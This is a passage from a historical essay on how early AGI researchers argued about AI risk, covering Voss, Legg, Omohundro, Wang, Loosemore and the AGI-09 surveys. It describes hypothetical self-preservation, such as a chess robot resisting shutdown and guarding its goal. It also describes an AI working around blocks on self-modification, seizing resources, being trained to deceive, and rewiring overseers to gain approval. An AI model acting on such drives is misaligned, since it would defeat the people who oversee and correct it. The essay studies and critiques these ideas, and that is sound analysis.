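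Voss thought people rarely asked whether an AGI with a mind of its own was more frightening than one without. He considered the one without, a mere tool, much more frightening, and this is the most original part of the lecture. In a hypothetical example that supports his case, a thousand people each have a powerful tool and an independent 1% chance of using it for something terrible. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99%. A machine that could recognize and refuse a terrible request would remove most of that danger.

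But if the same machine serves all thousand people, one error in its values could affect everybody at once, and there may be no better-behaved copy to stop it. So the comparison depends on how likely the machine is to have good values, which Voss had not shown.

Voss also wanted the machine to have a mind but no agenda. "We want them to do things for us," he said. But a machine that does what people want is close to the tool he feared. To refuse a murderer, it must care about something besides the murderer's instructions, and somebody has to build in that concern or explain how it arises.

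Voss expected people to rely on a personal AGI so heavily that they would soon be unable to tell its decisions from their own, and he thought they would be better for it. Bailey, who heard him speak in 2007, worried about this and asked whether anyone could really ignore the suggestions of such a clever assistant. This reliance would also make any flaw in the machine much harder to notice, even if it only gave advice. Voss asked whether AGIs would be "moral amplifiers" that make good people better and bad people worse. He expected them to make people more moral by helping them reason through their choices. But if they only amplify the morals people already have, a thoughtful machine is not much safer in the wrong hands than a tool.

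### Does it matter who builds it first?

Voss argued that a machine designed to kill the enemy would presumably have a different psychology from one designed to help people in their daily lives. This is plausible, since an army might train its AGI to deceive and attack, while a company selling assistants would have no reason to do so. The difference could matter a great deal if the first AGI surpassed everyone else within months.

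However, the argument weakens his case for trusting reason. If rationality makes a machine moral, the army's AGI should work out that its orders are wrong. If the army can prevent this by designing the machine differently, the outcome depends on the design, and the civilian builder needs a good design as well as a good purpose.

Voss's security monitor shows how a system can fail to learn its owner's purpose. The owner wants to keep burglars out, but the monitor learns what is normal by watching the building. If a dishonest guard carries out a box every evening during training, the monitor may learn that this is normal too. The owner's intention affects what it learns only through the choice of examples. Voss sensibly had the monitor raise its highest alarm at anything it had not learned to recognize, but he did not propose a similar rule for an AGI's own decisions.

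His company's history also shows how hard it is for a builder to stick to the original goal. Adaptive A.I. set out to build general intelligence, and commercial pressure turned its product into an answering system for phone calls. That change did no harm, but a company with a working AGI would face far stronger pressure from investors and probably from the military. Voss's good intentions would protect people only as long as he stayed in control.

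### What could have changed his mind

Voss said that his earlier work on rational ethics underpinned some of his claims about AGI's virtues. He also had "a strong sense" that AGIs would make people more moral, but acknowledged that he had not explored the question to any great degree. He did not base these views on observing the system's behavior. As a practical safeguard, his company had a core group of advisers who were trying to think ahead and guide the technology.

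Voss's team could have gathered some evidence from the system by putting a switch in the maze and checking whether the explorer learned to avoid it. If it had, this would have counted against the claim that self-preservation needs evolution. They could also have had one trainer reward helpful behaviour and another reward destructive behaviour, to see whether more capable versions became harder to corrupt. Voss's design was well suited to such tests because it was meant to let people retrace the machine's decisions step by step.

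His main claim, that reason leads to morality, was much harder to test. An animal-level program can't reason about ethics, so if it obeyed a cruel trainer, Voss could fairly say that it was not yet rational enough to know better. The phone system was no better as a test, because its programmers might have coded its good manners by hand. Only a machine near human level could test the claim, and Voss forecast that such a machine would far surpass its builders within months.

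That forecast was badly wrong about the date. In 2007 Voss still thought AI would almost certainly arrive within ten years and quite likely within five, but in *Concepts is All You Need*, Voss and Jovanović (2023) found little demonstrable progress towards AGI in the two decades since the term appeared. With more time to examine his premises, he kept his optimistic conclusion. Danaylov (2014), in *Peter Voss on AI*, introduced an interview with him under the claim that more intelligence will be good for mankind.

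## Shane Legg: from doubting Friendly AI to co-founding DeepMind

Unlike Voss, who trusted that a rational machine would also be a good one, Shane Legg thought a machine far more intelligent than people might well kill them. He still wanted to build one. He came closer than any other builder in Goertzel's circle to the Singularity Institute's view of the danger. He later helped found DeepMind, which became a leading AI company.

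Legg told TIME in 2023 that he had made his forecast for human-level AI more than two decades earlier, as a software engineer who had read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He gave it an even chance of arriving by 2028. He took this seriously enough to return to university in 2003, at an AI research institute in Lugano, Switzerland, where Marcus Hutter supervised his doctorate. He defended his thesis on 17 June 2008, according to a notice from the university, USI (*Machine Super Intelligence*, 2008). The thesis won the $10,000 Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence Prize, although Legg had by then called Friendly AI "bunk" on his blog.

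### What mathematics can prove about a powerful machine

The mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised AIXI's method of prediction, which no real computer can carry out. Some researchers hoped it would still help them find very general methods that a computer could run. Legg showed in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (June 2006) that no such method could be both powerful and simple.

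For any predictor that a computer can run, we can write a second program that looks at the predictor's next guess, 0 or 1, and outputs the opposite. The predictor gets this sequence wrong at every step, yet the second program is only slightly longer than the predictor. So a predictor able to learn every sequence that programs of up to n bits can produce must itself take about n bits to describe, even in its most compressed form.

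This complexity limits what can be proved. Suppose a program goes through all possible proofs in order, stops at the first one showing that some predictor has this power for a given n, and prints that predictor. The program needs to contain only the rules of proof and n. Say the rules take 10,000 bits and n is a million, which takes another 20. If the program found such a proof, about 10,000 bits would be enough to describe a predictor that needs about a million. That is a contradiction, so the search can never succeed. Predictors that powerful do exist, but nobody working within those rules can prove that any particular one is that powerful.

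Three months later Legg wrote about safety in two blog posts, "Friendly AI is bunk" (9 September 2006) and "Unprovability of Friendly AI" (15 September), both cited in Goertzel and Pitt's *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012). According to a 2016 summary by a reader of the blog Nintil, Legg argued that proving an AI both powerful and safe would include proving that it is powerful, which runs into the limits Gödel discovered.

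Legg's sketch of a proof did not hold up. Nintil's author, who shared his pessimism, wrote that in the end it "wasn't solid", and that the proof in Legg's thesis is a separate one. The reader also suggested a way around the argument. A mathematician could prove that a machine is safe if it is powerful, without proving that it is powerful. For instance, an engineer can prove that a chess program restricted to legal moves will never output an illegal one, without knowing how well it plays. Proving that an AGI acting in the world won't harm people is far harder, but Legg's theorem about prediction doesn't rule out such a proof.

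A sounder argument for his conclusion starts from Alan Turing's result that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish. If a checker could tell whether any given program will ever do harm, somebody could give it a program that runs a harmless computation and then does harm if the computation finishes. The checker's answer would reveal whether the computation finishes, so no such checker can exist. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, proved more generally that, for a sufficiently expressive AGI, any procedure for certifying safety must sometimes be wrong, leave some cases unsettled or need an impractical amount of computation.

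But a builder needs only one design that passes, even if the checker gives up on all the others, including safe ones. These theorems therefore don't rule out the Institute's hope of designing, from the start, an AI that people could prove safe. They are a bigger problem for anyone who builds an AGI by whatever method works and expects to prove it safe afterward.

Yudkowsky objected to people who declared Friendly AI impossible as soon as they heard of it. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* quotes him asking them to study the problem in the best available technical detail first. He wanted to avoid designs that run a separate risk of failure each time the AI modifies itself, but he denied that he was seeking perfect certainty.

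### What "friendly" would have to mean

Legg's other difficulty was with the word "friendly". He had managed to define intelligence, and the contrast shows what was missing. When Despres, in *Interview with Shane Legg*, asked him what a superintelligent machine would be, he described one that can achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments. He and Hutter had put this into a formula for the intelligence of an agent π:

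Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here μ is an environment, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes it, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there. The agent's score is the sum of these expected rewards over all environments, with simpler ones counting for more.

Each environment comes with its own rewards, and the formula takes them as given. An agent that excels at covering a planet with smiley faces, in an environment that rewards this, gets as much credit as one that excels at curing disease in an equally simple environment. To define friendliness the same way, somebody would have to replace V with a measure of how good an outcome is for people. Hibbard spent years on that problem. Goertzel also came to doubt that anyone could guarantee Friendly AI. He and Pitt pointed out that moral philosophers had long struggled to formalize human morality, and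 that a proof of friendliness might also need a formal description of the physical world.

Even without a definition of friendliness, an informal idea of harm is enough for some judgements, such as that a machine which kills its operators has failed. Legg's objection is much stronger against proving friendliness in advance than against testing, and he went on to favour building and testing.

### One horse or several

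In the 2008 comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Legg objected to solving Friendliness before having a design, then explained how he would proceed. Yudkowsky answered that Friendliness was not a module to add to an AGI, and that Friendly AI research was AGI research with the many unstable solutions ruled out. He told Legg to ignore rivals and deadlines, because having less time would not make the problem any easier.

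Legg replied that his point still held. The Institute was one small group among many, attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. It would probably not be the first to build AGI, so its work was unlikely to affect the future. Most AI researchers he talked to thought worrying about AGI safety was "nuts", even those who expected superintelligent machines within a few decades. His own aim was to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI". If somebody was going to switch on such a machine, he preferred one that would "only probably kill us" to one whose makers had never considered safety.

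The commenter Vladimir, who had argued with Legg earlier in the thread, agreed with part of this. He wrote that a plan with a known 1% chance of success would already count as a poor design for a Friendly AI, and that people should use it if doom was otherwise 99.9% probable. But he asked how anyone could know that a less rigorous plan had even that chance. Legg's argument needed an answer, because a builder can choose a "probably" fatal plan over an "almost certainly" fatal one only if he can tell which is which.

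In a 2009 blog post, Legg argued that the Institute was almost certain to fail because it was betting everything on a single, heavily constrained approach. He proposed instead an organization something like a venture capital firm for AGI. It would back several promising teams, drop those that made no progress, and develop general ideas about safety in the background. When one team began to make serious progress, it would focus on making that team's design as safe as possible.

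This plan is more definite than Goertzel's because it gives somebody the job of shifting the effort to safety. But the firm would still have to recognize serious progress when it came, and be able to slow down its most successful team when that team was most valuable to its investors.

### The Halloween scenario

On 31 October 2009 Legg gave a talk called "Machine Super Intelligence" to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London. The last of his 43 slides described a "Halloween scenario" for the early 2020s, which Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, wrote up two days later. It rested on three assumptions:

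- Desktop computers capable of a petaflop, or 10^15 operations a second, would be widely available.
- Researchers would have powerful algorithms for deep belief networks, a type of neural network with many layers.
- Neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward.

Legg had evidence for the last two. A program called MC-AIXI, a workable approximation of AIXI, had learned noughts and crosses, mazes and a simple form of Pac-Man without anyone programming in how to play them well. Neuroscientists could now switch parts of the reward system on and off in genetically modified mice. He had asked several researchers in the field whether they would understand the human system by 2020, and they typically expected that to happen well before then.

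He concluded that many groups would be working on brain-like AGI, and that some would get promising results and be allowed to use the supercomputers of the day, which would be a thousand times faster than desktops. There would still be no practical theory of Friendly AI. Wood thought that moving an almost human-level program to such a machine might suddenly produce a superintelligence, with completely unpredictable results.

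The computing forecast was good for supercomputers but somewhat optimistic for desktops. In 2022 the American supercomputer Frontier officially passed an exaflop, or a thousand petaflops. The best gaming graphics card of that year managed less than a tenth of a petaflop in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and came near one petaflop only at the low precision that neural networks can tolerate.

Legg was right about many-layered neural networks, though deep belief networks went out of fashion and nobody could fully explain how their successors worked. He was less right about the brain, because the most general systems of the early 2020s were language models, which owed little to research on mice and learned mostly by predicting text. Companies did give the most promising groups enormous computers, and there was no practical theory of Friendly AI.

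The scenario's sudden jump, in which a nearly finished program moves from a small machine to a huge one, did not happen in those years. Language models needed huge machines to become capable at all, so companies increased computing power with each generation and could test each model before training its successor. Legg therefore predicted the conditions for danger much better than he predicted how the danger would arrive.

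When Despres interviewed him after he had finished his thesis, Legg gave a similar forecast. He expected a boom in AI around 2020, then a decade of rapid progress. He thought machines would pass human level in the mid-2020s, though many people would not accept this. The risks of advanced AI would become practically important only after that. He wanted to make a significant contribution to safety but was "not expecting much", because the problem was so tricky. His ambition was to invent a powerful AGI in his lifetime and have it make the world much better.

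### The answers of 2011

In 2011 Legg, by then running research at DeepMind, answered questions about AI risk for the discussion site LessWrong. Assuming no global catastrophe, he put the chance of human-level AI at 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. When asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction, he said people would probably die out eventually, with technology playing a part, but he distinguished extinction within a million years from extinction within a year of human-level AI. For the second he answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate.

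Legg ranked AI as the top risk of the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. He thought prolonged suffering was unlikely, because a superintelligence that decided to get rid of people would do it efficiently.

Legg was less sure than Yudkowsky of a hard takeoff. He expected the human team that understood the first human-level machine to make it significantly superhuman, and thought it would probably start improving itself only then. He thought its progress after that could be very fast, or impossible if extra computing power brought diminishing returns.

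When asked whether researchers should make AI provably friendly before trying to build AGI, Legg called it "a chicken and egg issue". Researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work, so he thought any abstract analysis of its safety would be very shaky, although some theory could be useful. A LessWrong reader objected that understanding AGI is different from trying to build it, and that researchers could map out a range of designs and verify its safety before exploring it. The objection is fair in principle, but it would have been hard to act on in 2011, when nobody knew which range of designs to map.

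Legg also thought people should be on alert once a machine could learn a really wide range of games from what it perceived and transfer its understanding from one to another, because human-level AI would then be getting close. His own company was working towards that milestone. In 2013 DeepMind presented a program that learned several Atari games from the images on the screen, but it met only part of his test because it had to learn each game separately.

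### DeepMind, Google and the case for building

Legg met Demis Hassabis in 2009, while both were researchers at University College London. In 2010 they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman to develop AGI and use it to solve humanity's problems. Legg became chief scientist and later led the company's technical safety team. He told TIME that he often talked to job applicants about how soon AGI might come and what it might do, partly to see how they reacted. Lila Ibrahim, who became chief operating officer, said these conversations made her worry about her children's future.

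Google bought DeepMind in early 2014 for some $500 million and agreed to create an AI safety and ethics review board, according to NZEdge's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist*. This was an unusual condition for such a sale, and it shows that DeepMind's concern about safety went beyond blog posts. But Hibbard had predicted in 2003 that the owners of the largest computers would choose what AIs valued, whatever the researchers intended. Legg's 2009 plan depended on someone having the power to put safety first once a team got close to AGI. After the sale, Google held that power, and a review board could use it only as far as Google allowed.

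Legg's beliefs were consistent with each other. He thought that nobody could prove an AGI safe in advance, that it might well kill everyone, and that somebody would build it regardless. If all three are true, refusing to build leaves the job to people who worry less. The chance of a good outcome is then

Σ_i P(project i is first) · P(the result is safe if project i is first)

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each existing project has a 5% chance of producing a safe AGI if it wins. A more careful newcomer has a 15% chance of producing one if it wins, and a 20% chance of winning. Its entry would raise the overall chance of a safe AGI from 5% to 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 7%. Legg could therefore recommend building AGI while expecting that his own machine would probably be fatal.

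Yudkowsky would have put both the 5% and the 15% close to zero for any project without a theory, so joining would gain almost nothing. Legg had no measurement to counter this. He based his confidence on a comparison with colleagues who thought safety was nuts, but someone could be far more careful than they were and still not be careful enough.

The calculation also ignores the newcomer's effect on the other projects. If more competition left each project less time for safety and cut its chance by a third, the total would fall to about 4.7%, slightly worse than if the careful team had never joined. More competition did come in 2015, when the founders of OpenAI started a rival laboratory, partly because they did not want Google to build AGI first. Legg had warned in 2011 that companies and governments might secretly panic and start an arms race once mainstream researchers began to worry, but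 he did not mention that his own company's success might start one.

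## What the wider AGI conference circle thought

Legg, Goertzel, Voss and Hibbard all wrote about what an AGI might do to people, but most researchers at the AGI conferences did not, at least in the papers they presented there. The main programme of AGI-08, the 2008 conference in Memphis, had 41 papers. Judging by the titles, only Ronald Arkin's paper, on building ethics into lethal military robots, was about restraining a machine's behaviour. The others dealt with subjects such as reasoning, language, learning and the brain.

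A workshop after the conference included nine more papers. AGI-08's organizers wanted a discussion of AGI's social consequences that took account of the technical work, which they thought people discussing the subject elsewhere did not always know. Hibbard's paper was on open-source AI, and Goertzel and Stephan Vladimir Bugaj wrote about stages of ethical development in machines. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist from the Palo Alto company Self-Aware Systems, wrote the workshop paper that mattered most in later arguments about risk.

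### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that a machine with a harmless goal can still be dangerous. By "drives" he meant tendencies that any sufficiently advanced AI will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. He had ten minutes to explain this at the workshop on 3 March 2008. Arkin had joked that some of the audience might have preferred a talk about chess machines, so Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, explained why even a robot whose only goal is to play good chess would be dangerous.

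A chess-playing robot has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't play chess once it is off. This reason comes from its goal, whereas Voss held that such desires come from evolution. The robot also has a reason to acquire more computers and energy, because they would help it play better, and its goal gives it no reason to care whom it hurts in getting them.

The robot also has a reason to keep its goal, because it would judge any change by the goal it has now, as Yudkowsky and Hibbard also argued. Suppose it expects to play 1,000 games of chess if it keeps caring only about chess, and 500 if it comes to care equally about draughts. It now cares only about chess, so it will resist a change that would mean 500 fewer games of it.

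Omohundro knew of three exceptions. A machine might have the odd goal of having a utility function other than its present one. It might delete part of a very large utility function to save memory, if it expected never to need that part. Or it might give itself a desire for revenge and show this to its rivals so that they would believe its threats. He credited the last case to Carl Shulman.

In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), Steve Omohundro wrote that he thought it was hopeless to try to stop an advanced AI from improving itself. If its designers blocked access to its code, it would treat the block as another problem to solve. If they made it feel revulsion at changing itself, it might build other machines to do the computing it was not allowed to do.

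Omohundro also expected self-improving machines to become more rational in the economist's sense. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep driving in circles. If each trip costs $100, three trips leave them $300 poorer and back where they started. Competition and natural selection create pressure to fix only the weaknesses that somebody is currently exploiting, but a machine that inspects its own design could look for all of them. According to a theorem in economics, an agent with no such weaknesses behaves as if it were maximizing some utility function.

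The theorem supports Omohundro's case less than he suggested, because it doesn't specify the utility function. A machine could be perfectly consistent even if its only goal were to finish today's game and then stop. His argument about the off switch doesn't depend on the theorem, but the machine must have long-term goals, understand that people can switch it off, and be able to do something about it. An ordinary chess program considers only moves on a board, so it has no reason to prevent people from switching it off. Omohundro said that his argument applied to every system discussed at the conference, once it became powerful enough. That was plausible for the independent agents with lasting goals that many in the audience hoped to build.

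Omohundro did not ask AGI builders to stop. At the Singularity Summit the year before, Bailey heard him recommend teaching AIs the highest human values, such as love and compassion. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) wrote that he had seen no evidence that giving machines good goals was extremely hard, but that simple proposals tended to bring back the same behaviour in a more complicated form.

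### "Economics doesn't describe intelligence"

Omohundro had expected people to agree that there was a problem and start working out how to design safe systems. Instead, he recalled, some audience members stood up, red in the face, and shouted that economics doesn't describe intelligence. Others said he was treating machines as people, or that his argument applied only to evolved systems, only to emotional ones, or only to ones built on logic. He was describing his lectures in general, so this doesn't show how the Memphis audience behaved. The conference didn't treat him as an outsider, since he also sat on AGI-08's main panel on the future of AGI research, which Goertzel chaired.

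Goertzel called Omohundro a friend but did not accept his argument about AI drives. In Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, he said that the argument rested on evolutionary ideas and would hold only if many separate AIs competed for resources. He thought the future might instead belong to a "mindplex", a network of minds less distinct from each other than people are. The absence of competition is a poor objection to most of the drives, because even a chess robot with no competitors plays less chess if somebody turns it off.

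Goertzel's other objection was better. Muehlhauser had asked whether a superintelligence whose goal was to turn every molecule into a Mickey Mouse shape would ever give it up. Goertzel doubted such a machine was possible. Pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so he expected any real mind to run partly on unconscious processes, and thought these would make it drift away from some goals and towards others. He felt the Mickey Mouse goal was "out of harmony with the Cosmos" but admitted he had no rigorous argument for this.

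If the goals of real minds do drift, Omohundro's prediction that they will guard those goals becomes less certain. But a machine could drift away from kindness as easily as from a goal involving Mickey Mouse, which is roughly what Goertzel had feared in 2002. Drift is reassuring only if there is reason to expect it to go in a good direction, and Goertzel offered only his intuition.

### Pei Wang: education instead of design

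Pei Wang of Temple University, who edited the AGI-08 proceedings with Goertzel and Stan Franklin, thought that nobody could fix an AGI's goals in advance. He explained why in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, April 2012). He defined intelligence as the ability to adapt with too little knowledge and too few resources. An intelligent system must derive new goals from its original ones using beliefs that may be wrong, and the new goals can conflict with each other and with the originals. For instance, a household robot told to keep a home tidy might learn that visitors make a mess and start keeping them out, even when its owner wants company.

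So he thought that an AI's friendliness would come mainly from its education, and that demanding a safe design was like requiring parents to have only babies who would never become criminals. He expected researchers to learn how to educate AGIs by working with "baby AGIs". At the 2007 summit, Bailey got the impression that many would-be builders had also decided to rear an AI like a child. One of them, Sam Adams, had led an IBM project that aimed to match the abilities of a three-year-old.

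Wang did not claim that education would make AGI safe. He pointed out that teachers can't control everything a system experiences, that people would not agree on what to teach it, and that even a well-meaning system can do damage out of ignorance. Unlike Voss, he considered intelligence "morally neutral", because the same design could develop very different goals depending on its experiences.

Wang also argued that a system's original goals do not always dominate its decisions. Muehlhauser answered that a machine would protect its final goals for the reason Omohundro gave, so only its intermediate goals would change with experience. Wang did not respond to this point, and closed the exchange the next day by saying that both had made their beliefs clear. The disagreement is partly about how much control a mind has over its own learning. Omohundro's agent can foresee that a change will spoil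 its goal, while Wang's often lacks the knowledge or the time to notice.

Muehlhauser also wanted researchers to slow down work on making AI more capable and speed up work on safety. Wang thought that nobody had the evidence to ask others to slow down, and that safety would come from more research on all related topics. Muehlhauser asked whether the same reasoning applied to research on making bird flu deadlier, and Wang didn't answer directly. His position is a good reason to distrust promises of guaranteed safety, but not a reason to go ahead. A commenter on the dialogue pointed out that if building an AGI is like raising a child, but with a much less certain result, it sounds like a bad thing to attempt.

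Wang also wrote that most AGI researchers did not accept Yudkowsky's approach and had "not bothered to criticize it". Muehlhauser conceded that Friendly AI looked impossible at the time.

### Richard Loosemore: too intelligent to misunderstand

Richard Loosemore, a cognitive scientist who argued with both Goertzel and Yudkowsky on SL4, thought the frightening scenarios depended on one kind of design. In *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)*, Loosemore (2005) described an AI as an intelligence with an underlying motivational system that determines what the AI feels compelled to do. The default motive would be curiosity, without which "it just lies in the crib and dribbles".

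He made his full case in Loosemore (2014), *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. The nanny is an AI that is told to make people happy and decides to put them all on dopamine drips. Loosemore thought such a machine contradicted itself. It would know that its concepts are vague, its knowledge may be out of date and its reasoning sometimes has to be cut short. When its programmers told it the drips were a mistake, it would have every reason to suspect it had gone wrong. The scenario works only if it replies that it doesn't care. Loosemore called the assumption behind this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", and predicted that a machine built on it would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safe.

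He expected real AGIs to work differently. In his preferred design, a huge number of simple elements adjust to each other to satisfy many weak constraints as well as they can, so no single goal statement can take over. He counted the world's roughly seven billion people as working examples of this type, and knew of none of the logical type.

Loosemore also responded to Yudkowsky's example of a machine that must satisfy its programmers and does so by rewiring their brains until they approve. He asked why a machine that had to check with its programmers before acting would rewire them before checking. This is a fair point, because a rule that the machine must get permission first is different from a goal of getting as much approval as possible, and the example works only against the goal. Somebody would still have to make a machine that kept to the rule and didn't look for ways around it.

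His main argument confuses a mistake about how to reach a goal with a mistake in the goal itself. A machine that knows its reasoning is fallible has reason to check whether the drips will achieve its goal. If that goal is a certain chemical state in people's brains, it will find that they do. The programmers' protest shows that they wanted something else, but this gives the machine a reason to stop only if it already cares what they wanted. People are also weaker evidence for his design than he thought, since many have understood what others wanted and done something cruel instead. Researchers can now use language models to test whether understanding what people want leads to good conduct.

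### Hugo de Garis and J. Storrs Hall

Hugo de Garis made the bleakest forecast in the circle, though he was also an enthusiastic builder. At AGI-08 he and 13 colleagues presented a project to build an artificial brain for China from evolved neural networks. The full title of his workshop paper "The Artilect War", as dblp records it, describes a "bitter controversy" between "Cosmists" and "Terrans" over whether to build godlike machines, which de Garis called artilects. The Cosmists want to build them and the Terrans want to prevent it. He expected the two sides to fight a war later this century that would kill billions of people. He still sided with the Cosmists, because he thought creating godlike minds was important enough to justify the risk.

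De Garis therefore didn't need to believe that his work was safe. A better argument that AGI might kill everyone would not have changed his mind, because he disagreed with the Institute about what was worth risking. Goertzel had expressed a milder version of this view in 2004, but he also hoped and planned for people to survive.

AGI-09's *Conference Schedule* listed a debate between de Garis and J. Storrs Hall, titled "Artilect War or Utopia?", in a workshop that also had a panel on hard takeoff. Bailey reported in 2007 that Hall suggested giving machines something like a conscience, because fixed rules go out of date and a clever machine could rewrite them. Hall also suggested letting outsiders inspect the source code. He repeated the economist Robin Hanson's observation that people already live with superhuman psychopaths, namely corporations, and have survived. Hall thought outside audits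 were part of the reason. But an auditor who can understand a company's accounts might not be able to understand a superintelligence. A superintelligence also might not depend, as a company does, on people who may refuse to go along with a crime.

### What the surveys found

At AGI-09, held in the Washington area in March 2009, Goertzel, his father Ted and the risk researcher Seth Baum questioned 21 participants. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) lists eleven academics, six of them PhD students; six people who led research at independent AI organizations or information technology organizations; two researchers at large corporations; a non-profit administrator; and a software patent attorney. All but four said they were actively doing AI research.

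The survey asked participants to estimate the probability of a bad outcome for humanity if the first AGI able to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the US military or a profit-seeking company. Four put it above 60% for every builder. Only four gave the same figure for all three, and the rest disagreed about which was the most dangerous. Some worried more about the AGI itself, and others about the people controlling it. Many participants therefore shared Voss's view that it matters who builds the first AGI, but they didn't agree on who that should be.

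AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives the participants' median estimates for a machine passing the Turing test as a 10% chance by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Voss had expected AGI much earlier, within ten years. Legg's even chance of human-level AI by 2028 was also earlier than the median, though human-level AI and passing the Turing test are not quite the same milestone. Goertzel's methods were closer to the majority view. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) found in *How long until human-level AI?* that most participants preferred combining several approaches, as he did, to relying on one technique.

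These numbers are weak evidence about AGI researchers in general. Even in a random sample, four people out of 21 would be compatible with anywhere from about 5% to 42% of the whole group. This sample was not random, because people who think AGI is impossible or very distant had little reason to attend. "A bad outcome for humanity" could also mean anything from mass unemployment to extinction. In their own *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) found that the median participant gave human-level AI an even chance by 2050, but they called the survey a small study of a self-selected group that "doesn't prove anything in particular".

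Although its sample was small, the AGI-09 survey shows that some people who attended the field's conference thought success would probably turn out badly. They had no obvious motive to exaggerate, since this view reflected poorly on the field. However, Goertzel and colleagues did not say in their summary whether the four pessimists were building anything, and in principle they could have been the same four people who did no AI research.

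Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a larger survey in 2012 and 2013, published as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They invited 111 people from two AGI conferences in Oxford in December 2012, and 72 replied. This group's median date for an even chance of human-level AI was again 2040. On average, they gave a 28% probability that its long-run effect on humanity would be extremely good and 24% that it would be extremely bad, which Müller and Bostrom equated with an existential catastrophe. The 29 people who replied from a list of the 100 most-cited AI researchers gave averages of 20% and 8%.

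The AGI group therefore thought both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes were more likely than leading figures in ordinary AI did. Part of the difference may come from how Müller and Bostrom found respondents, because one of the Oxford conferences was about AGI's impacts and risks and would have attracted people who were already worried. But the result makes it hard to argue that AGI researchers kept building because, as a group, they thought the danger was negligible.

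Baum later surveyed projects instead of opinions in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017). He identified 45 projects in 30 countries and found that most were not active on safety, although most said they aimed to benefit humanity or advance knowledge. He worked largely from public information, so he could have missed undisclosed safety work. When he and two colleagues repeated the search in 2020, they counted 72 active projects. Most were far too small to be the leading competitors Yudkowsky had worried about in 2001.

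## Goertzel's "Scary Idea" essay of 2010 and the replies

Most researchers at the AGI conferences could ignore the Singularity Institute's warning, but Goertzel's readers pressed him to respond. When he blogged about his OpenCog project in 2010, people influenced by the Institute filled the comments. They told him that creating an AGI without a proof of Friendliness was essentially the same as killing everyone, and that they hoped OpenCog would fail. One wrote that anybody who went ahead without being 100% sure of safety was "committing the Holocaust". Other readers e-mailed to ask what he thought of the Institute's views.

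Goertzel (2010) answered on 29 October with *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, which defined the idea as the claim that progressing toward advanced AGI without a design for a "provably non-dangerous" one is highly likely to bring an involuntary end to the human race. The word "involuntary" excludes cases where people choose to become something more than human, as Goertzel himself hoped to. He complained that nobody had explained "provably" and suggested it might mean that safety follows mathematically from assumptions some responsible party finds reasonable. He did not specify whether that party was most of the world's scientists or the Institute itself.

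Goertzel accepted that AGI, like nanotechnology, biotechnology and narrow AI, could wipe out humanity. He objected to the claim that it was "highly likely" to do so, and he made the same objection when he restated his case in 2025.

### The four premises

Goertzel had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear logical argument for the idea. He asked readers to send him one if it existed. Meanwhile he put together his own version from four premises:

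- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to people.
- Human value is fragile as well as complex, so an AGI with roughly human values is likely to end up with little or no respect for them.
- Hard takeoffs are fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level, and people will have little hope of stopping one.
- A hard takeoff that starts from an AGI without a provably Friendly design is highly likely to produce a system that does not respect people's right to exist.

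He thought the argument made sense for anyone who accepted the premises. This was too generous, because a "fairly likely" event that is "highly likely" to end badly does not make disaster "highly likely". If a hard takeoff has a 60% chance of happening and a 90% chance of going badly if it does, the chance of disaster by that route is 54%. To justify a much higher estimate, the Institute would also have had to show that slower takeoffs usually end badly, or that a hard one was almost certain.

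Goertzel found the first premise reasonably plausible. He wondered whether enough real-world intelligence might bring a sense of connection with the universe and a reluctance to crush other beings, but he was no surer of this than of the opposite. In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, one reader went further and argued that a very intelligent machine would need empathy, or it would miss the gains from cooperating with people. Others asked him how much empathy he had for *E. coli*. Another reader brought up comparative advantage, the economic principle that explains why a surgeon who types well still gains by hiring a typist. But the surgeon can't turn the typist into a second surgeon, whereas a superintelligence might gain more by converting people than by trading with them, as the selfish AI would in Yudkowsky's 2003 example.

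Goertzel's better answer was that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. In the first part of their 2012 dialogue, he and Luke Muehlhauser discussed a class that Goertzel and his father had taught at Rutgers University in 2010. Anna Salamon of the Institute told the students in a guest lecture that a superhuman AGI was almost sure to destroy humanity unless its makers based it on an explicit theory of Friendliness. When Goertzel asked why, she gave the argument about random minds. He replied that he wanted to build a mind with friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like design, then raise it with care and bring it into society. As he remembered it, she fell back on saying that there was still some risk, and that with such high stakes it was better to be safe than sorry. He said he had had the same argument with five other people from the Institute or close to it.

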